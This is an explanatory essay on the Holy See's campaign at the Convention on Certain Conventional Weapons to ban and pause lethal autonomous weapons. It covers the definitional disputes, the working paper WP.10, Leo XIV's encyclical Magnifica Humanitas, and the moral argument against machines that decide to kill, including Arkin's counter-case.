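# The Holy See's campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and whether its reasoning extends to superintelligence

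## The Holy See, autonomous weapons and the Geneva weapons convention

Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human decision once someone has switched them on. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty through which states prohibit or restrict particular kinds of arms. Diplomats from the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, have used the meetings to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed the same weapons in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which concerns the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and it came out on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

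### The Holy See as a party to treaties

People use "the Vatican" to mean two separate entities. Vatican City State is a territory created by the Lateran Treaty, which the Holy See and Italy signed in 1929. The Holy See is the pope's government of the Church, and it has sent and received diplomatic missions since the fourth century. Both have legal personality under international law and so can enter into treaties, but the Holy See conducts diplomacy for both. When it signs for the territory, it adds a formula saying so, according to the Holy See Mission's *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer*. In the weapons talks it acts in its own name. It has no arms industry and no army beyond the Swiss Guard, so it would give up nothing under a ban.

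The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964. It chose that status over full membership, mainly to stay neutral in particular political disputes. Under a July 2004 General Assembly resolution, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, it may speak in the general debate, reply to others and circulate its own papers as official documents. It may not vote or put forward candidates. It could therefore speak about the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons but could not vote on them. It also has an observer mission in Geneva.

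The Holy See has a stronger position under the Convention. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists it among the treaty's 128 parties. A party may propose new rules, and because the parties decide by consensus, an objection from the Holy See formally counts as much as one from Russia or the United States.

### Which Church documents carry weight

The Church sets out its position on these weapons in documents that carry very different levels of authority for Catholics. The table ranks the five relevant kinds by that authority.

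| Document | Who issues it | Authority for Catholics | Use in diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | The pope, as a formal letter | Highest of the five | No legal force for states; gives diplomats their principles |
| Doctrinal note | A Vatican department, with the pope's approval | High, but below an encyclical | Supplies definitions and arguments |
| Papal message or address | The pope, for an occasion | Varies with its formality and with how often he repeats the point | Can reach heads of government directly |
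| Working paper | The Holy See's delegation | None as Church teaching | Can put definitions or treaty wording before the parties |
| Diplomat's statement | An envoy, at a meeting | None as Church teaching | Puts the Holy See's official position on the record |

An encyclical belongs to the pope's "ordinary magisterium", his everyday teaching authority, as the National Catholic Register explains. Catholics owe such teaching "religious assent", according to Ascension Press' *A Complete Guide to Pope Leo’s First Encyclical*, which takes the phrase from the Catechism, the Church's official summary of doctrine. This means sincere acceptance, which is less than the Church asks for a defined dogma. Theologians also distinguish moral principles from judgements about policy. A Catholic is freer to doubt that a particular treaty is the right tool than to doubt that some person must answer for a killing.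 Leo also addressed the letter to other Christians and to all "men and women of goodwill" (§16), who have only its arguments as a reason to accept it.

In negotiations, a working paper can carry more weight than an encyclical, because its definitions can end up in a draft treaty, whereas no delegation can amend an encyclical. The pope also draws on his diplomats' work. In §197 of his encyclical, Leo made one of their official positions part of papal teaching by writing that the Holy See "has recently observed" that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. The section is reprinted by CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations.

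### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, shows the mechanism clearly. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into a designated area without knowing where any target is. The drone searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the drone aborts the attack.

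In advance, people judge that active hostile radars are lawful targets as a class, assemble the library, and set how much confidence a match requires. But nobody chooses which particular radar the Harpy hits, or when.

This feature is central to the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a mandate to promote the law of war. Once the weapon is activated, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it applies force when the reading fits a generalized "target profile". The user cannot know beforehand who or what will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, as well as the close-in guns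 that warships use against incoming missiles, when those guns are in automatic mode.

A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in the ICRC's sense, because a person selects the target. The pilot, however far away, watches a video feed, chooses what to hit and fires. The drone is still not autonomous if it navigates by itself or if its missile locks on to a target that the pilot has already chosen.

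Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. These decision-support systems sift intelligence and propose people or places to attack. An officer then approves or rejects each proposal, and a separate weapon carries out any strike. A ban that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to this software, even though an officer who approves proposals every few seconds may be exercising very little judgement.

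### Why states have no agreed definition

States still do not all accept one legal definition of autonomous weapons. The American military counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select targets and apply force to them without further intervention by an operator. The United States told the UN in 2024 that it had not thought a working definition necessary for the talks, because the law of war applies to every weapon. But it conceded that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion had divided states over what the outcome should be.

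Much of the drafting in Geneva has concerned which verbs should define an autonomous weapon. In November 2024 the expert group that handles the subject provisionally settled on systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. It dropped "identify" in May 2025 and put it back that December. By then the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's running draft, covered systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. Sari warns that if a weapon must perform all three functions alone to count, a government could add a token human contribution to one of them and argue that its weapon falls outside the rules. Sari would keep only "select" and "engage" and read selection as including identification.

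China's position shows how much a definition can narrow a ban. Its delegation supports prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines as lethal systems that are autonomous, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately and learn on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that, according to analysts, such weapons would already be illegal. It also describes any ban as pre-emptive, because the Geneva discussions exclude existing weapons. But under the ICRC's definition, militaries have fielded autonomous weapons for years. A state's support for a ban therefore means little unless we know what it would count as an autonomous weapon.

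The expert group reached a compromise in September 2026. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, its chair called the result a "working characterization" and stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon is covered if a human sets only a category of targets and the system finds specific targets within it. The chair distinguished this from attacks whose planners have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. Türkiye accepted the wording on the understanding that it was only descriptive and created no new obligations.

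### Distinction and proportionality

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as to all others. Two of its rules recur in the debate.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection once they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The status of a person or an object can therefore change in moments. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. The status of tanks, warships and military radars, which lawyers call military objectives "by nature", is more stable.

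Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose an army has put an air-defence radar on the roof of an apartment block. The radar is a military objective, so an attack on it can satisfy distinction, but the attack may still be unlawful because of the families living below. Matching the radar to a stored signature helps identify it but gives no information about those families. Proportionality therefore requires a separate assessment, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine could ever make it.

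### How the Convention makes new law

The Convention consists of a framework treaty, which contains the general provisions, and separate protocols, which contain the bans and restrictions. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. Any party may propose another, as UNODA notes. A state joining the Convention must accept at least two protocols, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The protocol on blinding lasers binds 111 of the 128 parties. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that chose to join it.

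States usually hold long discussions before they negotiate a protocol. On autonomous weapons, they met informally from 2014 and moved the work to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. Despite its name, the Group is made up of government delegations, and the ICRC and campaigning organisations also attend. In its latest phase, the Group had to draft elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature, so delegations could work on wording while they still disagreed about whether it should ever become a treaty. The Group met for ten days in 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus in September.

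Only the parties, not the Group, can open treaty negotiations. They hold a review conference every five years; the sixth took place in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. The parties also decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one of them can block a proposal. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia's refusal was enough to keep the word "negotiate" out of the 2026 conference's outcome. The consensus rule favours governments content with existing law, because any one of them can block a change, while a government that wants new law has to persuade all the others.

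### Prohibition, moratorium and regulation

A prohibition forbids something outright and has no end date. It can apply to a thing or to an act. States prohibited the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, which rules out the weapon itself. They also prohibited attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons, but did not ban the weapons themselves.

Regulation allows a weapon under certain conditions. For example, the Convention's amended protocol on mines allows mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. Many governments want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. The Group's December 2025 draft takes this approach. It would forbid the use of inherently indiscriminate systems and calls for limits on how long, how widely and how often other systems may strike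 without a human.

The Holy See has asked for a binding ban on autonomous weapons and for a moratorium until states agree on one. A moratorium can be as strict as a ban while it lasts, but it ends when a stated condition is met, such as a treaty entering into force.

These distinctions also matter for superintelligence, which researchers define as AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term describes a level of ability, not a particular use, so a superintelligent system might never control a weapon.

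## What the Holy See asks states to prohibit

In November 2026 the Holy See asked the Convention's parties for an immediate moratorium on autonomous weapons and for a treaty that would permanently prohibit some of them and regulate the rest. In 2013 its diplomats had wanted only a discussion. They explicitly called for a prohibition in 2015, and by 2023 they were also asking for a moratorium. Over the same years they changed which weapons they said the prohibition should cover.

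### From a discussion to a prohibition

In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013), Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative at the UN in Geneva, began modestly by backing a proposal that the Convention's parties adopt a mandate "to start thinking about" the subject. He spent most of the speech on remotely piloted drones, which are not autonomous. He said the people who decide on drone strikes need training, good information and enough time to reach a sound ethical decision. The same demand would apply to an officer who approves targets that software suggests, so the Holy See's concern was wider than autonomous weapons from the start.

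Tomasi took a firmer line at the first informal expert meeting, on 13 May 2014. In a speech that Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) published in full, he said that well-programmed machines could not replace humans in decisions over life and death. He objected even to a machine that complied technically with distinction and proportionality, so better software could not remove his objection. He urged states to act before the technology spread and gave the protocol on blinding lasers as an example. That protocol is a ban, so the example suggested one, but Tomasi did not yet ask for it. His requests in November, in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (2014), were still mostly procedural. He wanted the parties to renew the mandate, keep an official record of the papers and debates, and eventually decide on "indispensable measures".

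The Holy See explicitly asked for a prohibition in April 2015. Tomasi told the next expert meeting that it was "wise to prohibit" robotic weapons that can kill and that escape effective human control, according to the text Vatican Radio (2015) carried. He explained that the prohibition was "not so much concerned with the autonomy of these systems" as with the combination of lethal power and a possible loss of control.

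### Loss of control and choice of target

The Holy See defined autonomy in a longer paper that accompanied the 2015 speech. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, eds., 2021) reprints the paper with other Holy See documents. Under the paper's definition, an autonomous weapon can "innovate", meaning it can adopt behaviour its responsible user neither foresaw nor prescribed. Such a machine can by definition escape control, so the Holy See wanted to prohibit it outright. The prohibition would also cover simpler automatic weapons if they were lethal and could escape their operators' control.

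It is unclear whether the 2015 prohibition would have covered the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars. People set the area it searches and the library of radar signatures it can attack. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur whose report opens the collection, calls it "indirect" supervision when a person fixes the area and the permitted actions and the machine acts within them. If indirect supervision amounts to effective control, the prohibition would not have covered the Harpy. But the Holy See wrote in the same paper that any lethal weapon must stay under "absolute human supervision", and nobody supervises the Harpy's choice of a particular radar.

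A year later, in a working paper of 7 April 2016, the Holy See changed its definition of an autonomous weapon to one that can identify, select and trigger action on a target without human supervision. It now treated the ability to learn or to rewrite its own program as a higher degree of autonomy, which a weapon did not need to meet the definition. The Harpy fits this definition much more clearly than the earlier one.

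The 2016 paper also lists three conditions for "significant" human control over a robot. A person must be able to disable the autonomous mode at any time. All the robot's possible behaviours must be known. The robot's environment must have clear boundaries, and the people, property and events inside it must be known or foreseeable. The paper's example of a repair robot in a nuclear power plant shows that boundaries alone are not enough. The plant has a well-marked perimeter, but a robot that could reprogram itself would be dangerous inside it even without a weapon.

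These conditions resemble the limits on area and duration that governments have since discussed for weapons they would regulate. In 2016, however, the Holy See concluded simply that the Convention should prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as it had prohibited other kinds of weapons. A weapon that met all the conditions would have a supervisor and so fall outside the definition, and the Holy See proposed no separate rules for it.

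### Prohibition before the weapons exist

Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who succeeded Tomasi, presented the 2016 paper and asked states to prohibit both the development and the use of autonomous weapons. He argued that states had mostly restricted weapons, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines, only after "grave human tragedies", and that this time they could act before one happened. He repeated the appeal in a November 2018 speech. The Catholic Spirit's article *Vatican official* summarized it as a call to prohibit "killer robots" before they become reality.

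Whether autonomous weapons already existed depends on the definition. The ICRC's definition, which The Catholic Spirit also cited, includes even landmines, so a pre-emptive ban makes sense only for more advanced machines.

Two members of the Holy See's Geneva mission, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, had such machines in mind when they wrote the editorial for the collection that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi edited. They wanted states to consider prohibiting the research and development of "innovative" armed robots when no person supervises their programming, piloting or learning. They did not oppose autonomous weapons "on which a human agent retains supervision". The editorial is not an official position, but it suggests that some of the people who worked on the campaign were thinking of machines much rarer than the Harpy.

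### The 2021 working paper and the call for a treaty

For the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the Holy See submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, on translating ethical concerns into a "normative and operational framework". Diplomats in Geneva used that phrase for whatever the talks might produce, whether or not it was a treaty. At the conference, Monsignor John Putzer, the mission's chargé d'affaires, was disappointed with the expert group's results and pressed more directly for an international agreement, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). He also called it imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems".

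Putzer's wording went beyond prohibiting one class of weapons by adding a duty to supervise every weapon that a state keeps. A treaty with both provisions would have to say which weapons states must give up and how people must supervise the rest, which is the outline of a two-tier approach. Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, used almost the same words about oversight two years later.

### The moratorium

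On 26 September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher urged the UN General Assembly to pause autonomous weapons for long enough to negotiate an agreement on them, as The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reported. Talks that require consensus can last for years, and without a pause armies can keep buying the weapons in the meantime. Any government can also declare a moratorium for its own forces without going through the Convention, but a government that stops alone has no assurance that its rivals will stop too.

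At the G7 summit in Italy on 14 June 2024, Pope Francis urged heads of government to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", beginning with a commitment to greater human control. He added that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He did not mention a treaty or a moratorium in this passage. He made a similar call at a conference on AI ethics that July, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

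*Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then the Holy See's observer in Geneva, spoke to the expert group in March about keeping humans in control of decisions. In August, Balestrero (2024) quoted Francis's call for a ban in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, then asked for a "solid legally binding instrument" and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium on the development and use of all autonomous weapons. He also supported the chair's plan to identify which systems are "wholly or partially incompatible" with international law and to set "prohibitions and restrictions accordingly", which would prohibit some systems and restrict others.

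These requests are compatible if they apply at different times. The moratorium would be the strictest stage, because it would halt every autonomous weapon. Once a treaty took effect, states could resume work on the weapons that it restricted but did not ban. A government that opposes a complete ban might therefore accept the treaty but refuse the moratorium.

*The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, from the Catholic Bishops’ Conference of England and Wales, supports a moratorium until states negotiate a binding treaty "ensuring human supervision". On that wording, a treaty that required supervision could end the moratorium without banning any named type of weapon.

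In 2024 the Holy See's mission in New York, headed by Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, supported the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight", and urged restraint in the meantime. The Holy See welcomed the same target in another statement that year.

The Holy See's later calls for a treaty omitted the qualification about control. In May 2025 the Holy See supported a treaty "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 2026", and in October it again asked for a treaty by 2026. This shorter wording means the same thing if an autonomous weapon is by definition one that no human controls, but covers far more if the term includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. In its October statement the Holy See also expressed concern about all weapons that operate without meaningful human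 control, so a deliberate change of policy is unlikely.

### The working paper of November 2026

The Holy See repeated its request in several places in 2026. In February, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, who is responsible for multilateral diplomacy at the Vatican's Secretariat of State, addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Holy See* (2026). Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported the Holy See's assessment that humanity had reached "a critical juncture" and that the institutions states built after the Second World War to prevent catastrophe stood largely on the sidelines.

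On 30 October, just over two weeks before the Seventh Review Conference opened, Leo XIV made his own appeal. Constantin (2026), in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*, reported it as a call to ban lethal autonomous weapons and quoted the pope's remark that "machines are tools, not persons".

The most detailed proposal is the working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, dated 19 November, one day before the conference ended. It probably came too late to have much effect on the outcome, but it gives the Holy See's starting point for later talks. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists its four parts: an introduction and sections on what human dignity requires of these weapons, the need for "effective and self-aware human agency", and the way forward.

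The Holy See started from the expert group's final report of 3 September and asked states to turn what they had learned into concrete rules, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes its description of a form of war that AI has made "faster and more impersonal", partly by turning victims into data.

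On dignity, the Holy See worries that leaving lethal decisions to AI separates the people in charge from the human cost of war. It adds that efforts to keep peace and rebuild afterward depend partly on how the sides fought. On agency, it argues that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that no machine can exercise, so lethal decisions must stay under what *Magnifica Humanitas* calls "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

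The Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons, "with a clear and specific prohibition" on systems that target human beings and systems "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". It also asked for a legally binding agreement and wanted the moratorium to hold until states concluded one.

The sentence does not make fully clear whether the specific prohibition belongs to the moratorium or to the treaty. InfoVaticana places it in the treaty, which would also regulate the remaining systems. That reading makes better sense because a moratorium would already halt every autonomous weapon, so prohibiting some of them adds something only if the prohibition continues after the moratorium ends.

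The Holy See also warned, in a passage quoted by Catholic Culture, that if opposing forces both rely on algorithms, unforeseen interactions between them "could trigger a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". Neither ground for the specific prohibition deals with this danger directly. Two fleets of uncrewed drones might attack only each other and still draw their governments into a war. The rules for the permitted weapons would have to address that case, perhaps by requiring that commanders be able to halt an exchange before it spreads.

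### An international organisation for AI

In WP.10 the Holy See also revived a 2021 proposal for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence. According to The Star, Gallagher said in 2023 that such a body would help countries exchange science and technology for peaceful uses and promote the common good. InfoVaticana, however, says the organisation proposed in the 2026 paper would supervise the development of these systems.

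Governments could set up an exchange without restricting any weapon, and many would have reason to join. Supervision would require them to reveal what their militaries are building, which is a much larger concession. The International Atomic Energy Agency does both kinds of work for nuclear technology, promoting peaceful uses and checking that states do not divert material to weapons. Its inspectors can measure uranium, but much of what makes a drone autonomous is software, which an army can copy or replace without visibly changing the aircraft. An AI organisation with supervisory powers would therefore need access to code and test records, and probably to the target profiles stored in the weapon.

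### Which weapons the treaty would prohibit

The wording of WP.10 makes clear whether some weapons would be prohibited, but leaves others in doubt. The table uses a literal reading of the phrases about targeting people and accidental casualties.

| Autonomous system | Does it target people? | Can its users expect accidental casualties? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-missile gun on a warship in empty waters | No | No | Regulation |
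| Anti-missile system beside a busy airport | No | Possibly, from debris or a mistaken shot at an airliner | Depends on the site and the safeguards |
| Drone that hunts tanks where there are no civilians | Its profile describes a vehicle, but a crew is inside | No bystanders are present | Unclear |
| Drone that hunts trucks on a public road | Its profile describes a vehicle, but a driver is inside | Yes | Prohibition |
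| Drone that hunts people | Yes | Makes no difference | Prohibition |

An anti-missile gun is the easiest weapon to permit because it fires only briefly, close to the ship it protects, at objects with nobody aboard, and its crew can switch off the automatic mode. These limits come close to meeting the conditions for significant control in the Holy See's 2016 paper. The moratorium's ban on "use" could still require navies to turn off the automatic mode on guns they have had for decades, unless states interpret the request in line with the Geneva talks, which have left existing weapons aside.

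The phrase about accidental casualties becomes important near an airport or a city, and it is stricter than humanitarian law. The law's proportionality rule weighs expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, but the Holy See's prohibition applies whenever users can expect accidental casualties, whatever the advantage. States would have to decide how likely a casualty must be before it counts as expected, because almost any weapon can kill a bystander in some circumstances.

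The drone that hunts vehicles is the hardest case. Its software looks for the shape or heat of a tank, so technically it targets an object. But a successful strike will probably kill the soldiers inside, and the attacker foresees their deaths and usually intends them. Read literally, the wording could leave this drone in the regulated group while prohibiting one that attacks the same soldiers after they climb out.

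That result is hard to reconcile with Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The drone selects one tank over another, and so determines which crew dies. To hold to his principle, the Holy See would have to extend "target human beings" to weapons that attack occupied vehicles. It could also accept the narrower reading to secure a treaty, since many armies would be more willing to give up machines that hunt individuals than machines that destroy armoured vehicles.

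Military trucks share public roads with civilian ones, so anyone who releases a truck-hunting drone there can expect it to kill people by mistake. The same drone might not be prohibited over an evacuated battlefield, because the wording covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. Commanders would therefore have to consider both the weapon and where and when they use it.

The wording prohibits a drone that hunts people however accurate it is, even if its makers show that it strikes fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales accepts that some autonomous weapons may be more precise and reduce the influence of fear or vengeance, but holds that human supervision matters more.

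### Bans and moratoriums in the press

Newspapers often reduce these requests to one word. CathNews covered Balestrero's speech of August 2024 in *Vatican calls for ban on killer robots* (2024), while the National Catholic Register's headline announced a call for a moratorium. Each headline is correct about part of the speech, but the first suggests a permanent rule against all autonomous weapons, and the second could suggest that the Holy See wanted only a delay. Both omit Balestrero's support for restrictions on weapons that would remain legal.

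InfoVaticana's headline on WP.10 accurately reported the call to prohibit weapons that choose people as targets, but left out the wider moratorium. Catholic World Report described the proposed agreement as one to regulate and control autonomous weapons. This wording matters when states count their allies, because a government that supports "regulation" may be unwilling to prohibit anything.

Other headlines are broader. Crux wrote of a moratorium on "AI weapons development", which could also cover software that only recommends targets. Constantin's headline uses Leo XIV's phrase "disarm AI", by which the pope means freeing AI from military, commercial and political races for dominance. A weapons treaty could achieve only part of that.

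In §§197–200 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo sets requirements for the military use of AI, above all human control, but does not call for a treaty ban. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* quotes his statement that "No algorithm can make a war morally acceptable." The demand for a treaty comes from the diplomats' statements and working papers, which have no authority as Church teaching. The call for a ban comes from shorter papal appeals, such as those of June 2024 and October 2026. A Catholic defence minister could therefore accept all the encyclical's requirements and still argue that national rules would meet them better than a treaty.

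## The moral argument against machines that decide to kill

The Holy See would ban drones that hunt people no matter how accurate they are, so its case has to rest on who makes the decision to kill, not on evidence about mistakes. Leo XIV makes that case in §§197 and 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the Holy See's diplomats presented parts of it in Geneva in 2024 and 2026.

### The argument step by step

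In §198, as the American bishops' conference, the USCCB, quotes it, Leo writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, a phrase wide enough to cover more than weapons. He leaves some steps out. With the diplomats' texts to fill the gaps, the argument about lethal decisions is roughly this:

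1. Moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
2. Machines have none of these.
3. So machines cannot make moral judgements, however well they calculate.
4. A decision to kill requires a moral judgement.
5. People may not entrust a decision to something that cannot make the kind of judgement it requires.
6. So people may not entrust decisions to kill to machines.

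The diplomats are most explicit about what machines lack. WP.10, the working paper of November 2026, says machines "can make only calculations", as quoted by Catholic World Report. According to Merlo, Archbishop Balestrero called machines "objects and not subjects" in March 2024 and said they cannot think, feel, decide or answer for what they do.

Most of the disagreement is about the steps Leo leaves unstated. People already let machines act in matters of life and death. An implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart without anyone approving the shock at that moment, and people accept this because the patient agreed to the device and the shock is meant to save him. The principle about entrusting decisions therefore applies only where a decision needs its own moral judgement. Perhaps every killing in war needs one, or perhaps a commander can make the judgement in advance for a whole class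 of targets.

In August 2024 Balestrero added Pope Francis's distinction between a "choice" and a "decision". A machine produces "technical algorithmic choices", as when the Harpy drone dives on one radar rather than another. A decision also takes into account the values at stake and the duties that follow from them. On this account a machine never decides to kill, so when an army lets software select a victim, no one makes that decision.

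This helps against an objection by the philosopher Michael Robillard in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). Robillard accused opponents of autonomous weapons of inconsistency, because they describe a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. He argued that if the machine really decides, it is an agent and we should hold it responsible. If it does not, the decisions belong to the people who built and deployed it. The Holy See can accept the second claim and still object, because those people decided to release a weapon without deciding whom it would kill.

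The Holy See also has grounds that do not depend on this argument. Crux quotes Monsignor Pacho as saying in February 2026 that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, the human capacity for moral judgement disappears, "as does the burden of responsibility, dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict". Balestrero had also cited human dignity in 2024. The table shows which of these grounds would still hold if the machines outperformed soldiers.

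| Ground | Claim | If machines made fewer errors than soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity in practice | Machines apply humanitarian law badly | Fails |
| Incapacity in principle | A machine makes no moral judgement even when it hits a lawful target | Holds |
| Responsibility | Nobody can fairly answer for a wrongful killing | Holds, though there would be fewer such killings |
| Dignity | Letting a machine select a person to kill wrongs that person | Holds |
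| Threshold | Leaders who risk fewer of their own people go to war more readily | Holds, and may grow stronger |

### Could a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for lethal autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He started from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about a tenth admitted to unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

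Arkin argued that a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine readings from many sensors faster than a person. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of interpreting new information to fit what one already expects. Arkin's example was the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter.

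Arkin had already described a design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A component called the ethical governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapon. The robot may fire only if its orders oblige it to engage the target and no rule from humanitarian law or the rules of engagement forbids it. The governor then searches for a weapon and an aim point that keep the expected harm to civilians low. If it finds none that keeps the harm within the limit for a target of that military value, the robot does not fire. Arkin asked only that the robot do better than people in the same situation, not that it be perfect.

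Some of the advantages Arkin claims do not require autonomy. The operator of a remotely piloted vehicle is also out of danger and has no need to shoot first. Software can warn that operator about a school near the target or refuse to release the weapon, while a person still makes every decision to fire. Arkin's case for full autonomy therefore depends on cases where a person would be too slow, could not communicate with the vehicle, or would judge badly.

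The ethical governor also needs someone to set the limits. It can compare an estimate of civilian deaths with a number that a person has attached to a target, but humanitarian law has no formula for that number. A bridge may have great military value until the enemy column crosses it, and very little afterward. That supports the Holy See's claim in WP.10 that proportionality requires human virtues. But if the claim means that machines will always get these assessments wrong, it is a risky prediction, since machines already recognize objects far better than they did in 2010. The Holy See would be safer arguing that a machine's output is not a judgement even when it is correct.

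The Holy See has not always distinguished the two. In its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, its delegation told the UN Disarmament Commission that these weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects capable of complying with" the law. A machine can comply by keeping its behaviour within the rules, as a car with a speed limiter complies with the speed limit, but it cannot understand a rule and choose to obey it. Arkin's argument requires only the first kind of compliance. The delegation's claim is plausible only if it means the second, so Arkin could accept it without changing his argument.

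Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) gave the fullest philosophical defence of the incapacity argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They first argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a robot that follows rules cannot reproduce it. This argument is weaker in one respect now that engineers train neural networks on examples and do not have to write the rules down. The Holy See's wording is broader. In 2021 its ambassador in Geneva said that moral judgement could not be "programmed into" a machine, as the National Catholic Register reported, and Leo now contrasts judgement with calculation of any kind, which includes what a neural network does.

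Their other argument is that even if a machine made exactly the decisions a good person would make, or better ones, it would not make them for the right reasons, because it has no reasons of its own. They compared it to a sociopath who joins the army and has no concern for the people he kills. Many people would not want him on the battlefield even if he followed every rule.

The comparison shows that something is missing from the machine's decisions, but not how much that matters. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser described those decisions as deficient in at least one respect, which leaves open whether other considerations could outweigh the deficiency. Suppose a robot would kill five civilians in an operation in which soldiers would kill fifty. Someone who judges actions by their results will send the robot. Leo's rule in §198 has no exception for that case. His rule fits the Catholic moral teaching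 that some acts are wrong whatever good comes of them, but a government that does not share that teaching will want to know why saving forty-five lives does not justify sending the robot.

Many philosophers of mind think that the human brain is, in the relevant sense, a very complicated calculator, in which case an artificial one might someday have a conscience. The Holy See rules this out. Balestrero said that no set of algorithms, "no matter how complex", could replicate human moral judgement. A government could support a treaty without agreeing with him, on the grounds that no existing machine has a conscience. But its support would then depend on present technology, and it might want to reopen the question later.

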